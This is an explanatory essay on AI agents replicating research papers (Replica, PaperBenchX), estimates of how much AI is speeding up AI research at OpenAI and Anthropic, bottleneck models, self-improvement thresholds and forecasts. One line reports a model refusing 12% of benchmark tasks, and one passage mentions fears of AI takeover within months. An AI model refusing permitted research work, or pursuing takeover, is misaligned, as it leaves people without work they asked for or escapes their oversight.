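Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, automated most of that work. Their task set, Replica, has 310 tasks drawn from 100 papers. In each task, the agent has an hour to reproduce one figure that the researchers have blanked out of the paper. An hour is often too short for the original experiment, so the agent has to design a smaller one that tests the same claim. One AI model writes the rubric and another grades the result. Falck and colleagues checked the grades against 117 rankings by 20 people who had doctorates or were working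 towards them.

Falck and colleagues also used Replica to train Faraday, a fairly small model that directs OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. The AI judge preferred Faraday to both GPT-5.5 alone and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from test papers in other sciences. Human experts agreed that Faraday was better in the cases they compared, but the judge had already put Faraday ahead in those cases. Their check could therefore reveal where the judge had overrated Faraday but not where it had underrated the others.

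*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) has much longer tasks and covers only subjects outside mainstream machine learning, such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. It gives agents 93 papers and the specialist simulation software for each field, with time limits of 4 to 72 hours. The agent has to reproduce one key experiment, and as in PaperBench, the evaluators rerun its work from scratch. Most of the tasks are private to limit contamination. Before each task was added, an expert got a reference solution running, which shows that the task is possible but not how well a person would do in the same time.

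OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59%, but it passed the 90% mark that counts as a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks, or 14%. For 71 of the tasks, none of the ten agents produced a full reproduction. The 59% can't be read as an advance on Claude's 21.0% in PaperBench, because the subjects, task scope and judge are all different. The order of the leading agents also means little. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 averaged 58%, but it refused 12% of the tasks, for which the evaluators used an older model's work. The AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the ten models tested.

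All ten agents scored lowest on the validation stage, which requires analysing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra earned 73% of the available credit for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for validation. On one task, about coupling light into an optical chip, it earned full credit for running the simulation but only 42% for validation.

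## What the scores imply for automated AI research

An agent can win Kaggle medals or partly replicate a paper without being able to replace the people who build AI systems. The argument that runs from such scores to an intelligence explosion needs four premises:

1. Agents match experts on bounded tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a way to score the result.
2. Bounded tasks make up much of AI research.
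3. Neither the remaining work nor the supply of computing power holds progress back.
4. Faster research produces AI that speeds research up further.

Benchmarks can support the claim that agents match experts on bounded tasks, but they provide little evidence for the rest of the argument. That evidence has to come from how AI companies work, and the companies control most of the data.

### From bounded tasks to research work

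Agents now usually match skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. They do worse on tasks that need judgment, and they rarely reproduce a paper's experiment in full. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) describes the model as a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well at training a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

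The models do worse at ordinary office work than their benchmark scores suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its own capabilities index. Epoch doesn't train frontier models, so this is only indirect evidence of how well the models would do the work of organisations that do.

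OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that the research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, though in June agents had put in less effort than people. By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents was using over $600 of model time a day at external customer prices. By November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in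 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. These figures measure how much work researchers give to agents, including any time agents spend on attempts that fail.

OpenAI's November data are more informative because they cover success as well as use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finished research tasks without human help:

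| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates at least doubled in seven months, but agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in each group. Researchers presumably delegate tasks they expect agents to do well, so the rates for all research work would probably be lower.

Success also varied a lot by type of work. OpenAI estimated a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. That code is ordinary engineering, and programs can test much of it. So the work that agents can't yet do alone includes some difficult programming as well as deciding what to study.

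AI systems have some ability to make those decisions. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Choosing between someone else's two ideas is much easier than coming up with a good one, but it is part of a researcher's job.

### How a bottleneck limits the gain

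Suppose a research project takes ten days, and AI makes six days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those six days shrink to 0.6, the other four don't change, and the project now takes 4.6 days. It has become about 2.2 times faster. In general, if a share s of the work becomes g times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g)

When s is 60%, even an infinitely fast AI would leave four days of work, so the overall speed-up can't exceed 2.5 times. Making the AI a hundred times faster instead of ten times raises the overall speed-up only from 2.2 to just under 2.5. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold would make it 5.3. Once agents are fast, increasing the share of the work they can do therefore matters more than making them faster.

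The formula assumes that the shares of work are fixed and that the steps happen one after another, but neither is quite true. Researchers can change their methods when one kind of work takes less time, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard and testing two. They can also plan the next experiment while several agents work on the current one.

Economists describe this flexibility with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. If β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and coding becomes g times faster, the overall gain is

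U = [β · g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, neither kind of work can replace the other, and the result is 2.2, as before. With σ = 0.5, it is 2.9. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes g^β, which gives 4.0 here and grows without limit as g increases. The same tenfold improvement in 60% of the work could therefore produce an overall gain of a little over twofold or about fourfold, depending on σ, and nobody knows the right value of σ for AI research.

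Thomas Kwa, who led METR's time-horizon study, has applied this reasoning to Anthropic. He assumes that work other than coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that this work is a strict bottleneck, and that researchers divide their time sensibly. Under these assumptions, faster coding can at most double the code they produce. A much larger increase would mean either that code is replacing other work or that much of the code adds little to the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

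Computing power is a separate constraint, because agents that write experiments faster still need chips to run them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. If computing power doesn't change, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, makes the same point without the equation, arguing that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast. So if a company measures a doubling in its rate of progress and has not added computing power, AI has probably sped up the research work itself by much more than a factor of two.

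OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments in August, but Pogorelec notes that the rise coincided with greater use of agents and more available computing power. It is hard to separate the effect of the agents from that of the added computing power.

### What happens when people use the models

Small experiments can measure the gain directly. In METR's uplift pilot, published on 30 November 2026, people with Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as those with Opus 4.6. METR assigned the models at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect more skilled people choosing the newer model.

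However, this result comes from one task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full studies. The task also has a clear numerical goal, and agents are strongest on tasks of that kind. If the same 1.8-fold gain applied to 60% of the time a research project takes and the rest didn't change, the whole project would be only about 1.4 times faster.

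The pilot also compares two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. Comparing work with and without AI has become difficult. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower in METR's trial of early 2025. METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the estimated speed-up too low. Some participants also ran several agents at once, so METR could not reliably measure how long each task took.

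Another approach is to study the progress of a whole company. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work at the company, including about fifteen staff interviews, with access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

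The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

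METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Tadepalli disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and when that extra computing power is counted separately, AI's share falls below half. The argument rests on incentives and a model, so it shows how the share could be lower without establishing that it is. The argument also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, AI indirectly caused their contribution too.

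Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Halfway through the study, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR took no payment and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

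### Whether faster research keeps getting faster

An intelligence explosion requires a feedback loop in which each generation of models shortens the time needed to develop the next. A twofold acceleration does not yet meet that condition. If each generation used to take a year to develop and now takes six months, progress is fast but steady.

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7, and the total never exceeds 60 months however many generations follow. Physical limits would stop the process long before then, but AI could improve a great deal first. If new ideas instead become harder to find as quickly as AI gets better at finding them, every generation still takes 12 months and there is no intelligence explosion.

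The important question is whether the acceleration is continuing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop), Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that pattern less well. Including the newest of them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

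*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence that the remaining work and computing power won't hold progress back, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". People were therefore still involved in AI research at Anthropic until at least late October.

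### How companies turn evidence into decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that set thresholds for this kind of capability and require stronger precautions once a model crosses them. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has High and Critical levels. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement in November 2026, making it the first model with that rating that the company has released. The cheaper Sol fell below the High threshold.

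In 2025, OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.2's ability to do AI research included MLE-bench and PaperBench. A year later, the company was also publishing measurements of its own research. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on a capabilities index. These measurements address more directly whether AI is speeding up research, but outsiders can't repeat them as they can a public benchmark.

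The Critical level has attracted more criticism. A model reaches it if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A forum post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this halt would come far too late. Six months at five times the 2024 pace is two and a half years of progress, which the post rounds up to three.

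The post also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has crossed the line. In the GPT-5.5 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which OpenAI named no outside evaluator. The policy doesn't define "generational improvement" or specify how many months count as "several". The post recommends a halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body measuring it.

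That would be a clearer rule, but METR could not apply it reliably today. Two months is about 330 working hours, over twelve times the longest horizon METR has reported, and it already has too few human completion times for much shorter tasks. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for giving Astra the High rating when it could have argued for a lower one, but that rating still allowed the company to release the model. A Critical rating would oblige OpenAI to stop development, so the company, which rates its own models, would be much more tempted to find reasons against one.

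Anthropic's threshold is lower. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Because the policy counts expected progress, Anthropic can act before the acceleration shows up in its data, but expectations are even harder for outsiders to check.

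During 2026, Anthropic moved closer to its reviewers' position. When METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, it agreed that Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of this kind but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

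In a document published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. There it put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely to be too high than too low. From the private figures, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

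In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic already had. The main public estimate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the data could support either view.

### Forecasts

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. The acceleration had surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Cotra calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

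*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a more sceptical forecaster. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research soon. He sees a more than 50% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts that chance at around 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040, but both think the probability is high enough that society needs a serious plan.

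The case for a rapid loop has become stronger over the past year. Agents have improved quickly at the tasks that tests can score, research at one leading company appears to have accelerated, and the evaluators with the best access found nothing that would obviously stop the loop. The case is weakest for work that tests measure poorly. If that work remains slow, it will take up a growing share of researchers' time and increasingly limit how fast research can progress.

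Even if AI quickly automates AI research, the effects outside AI companies could come later. A laboratory could double its rate of progress while hospitals, courts and most companies took years to use the results. That delay would offer little protection against dangers that arise inside an AI company, where researchers already use agents throughout the day.
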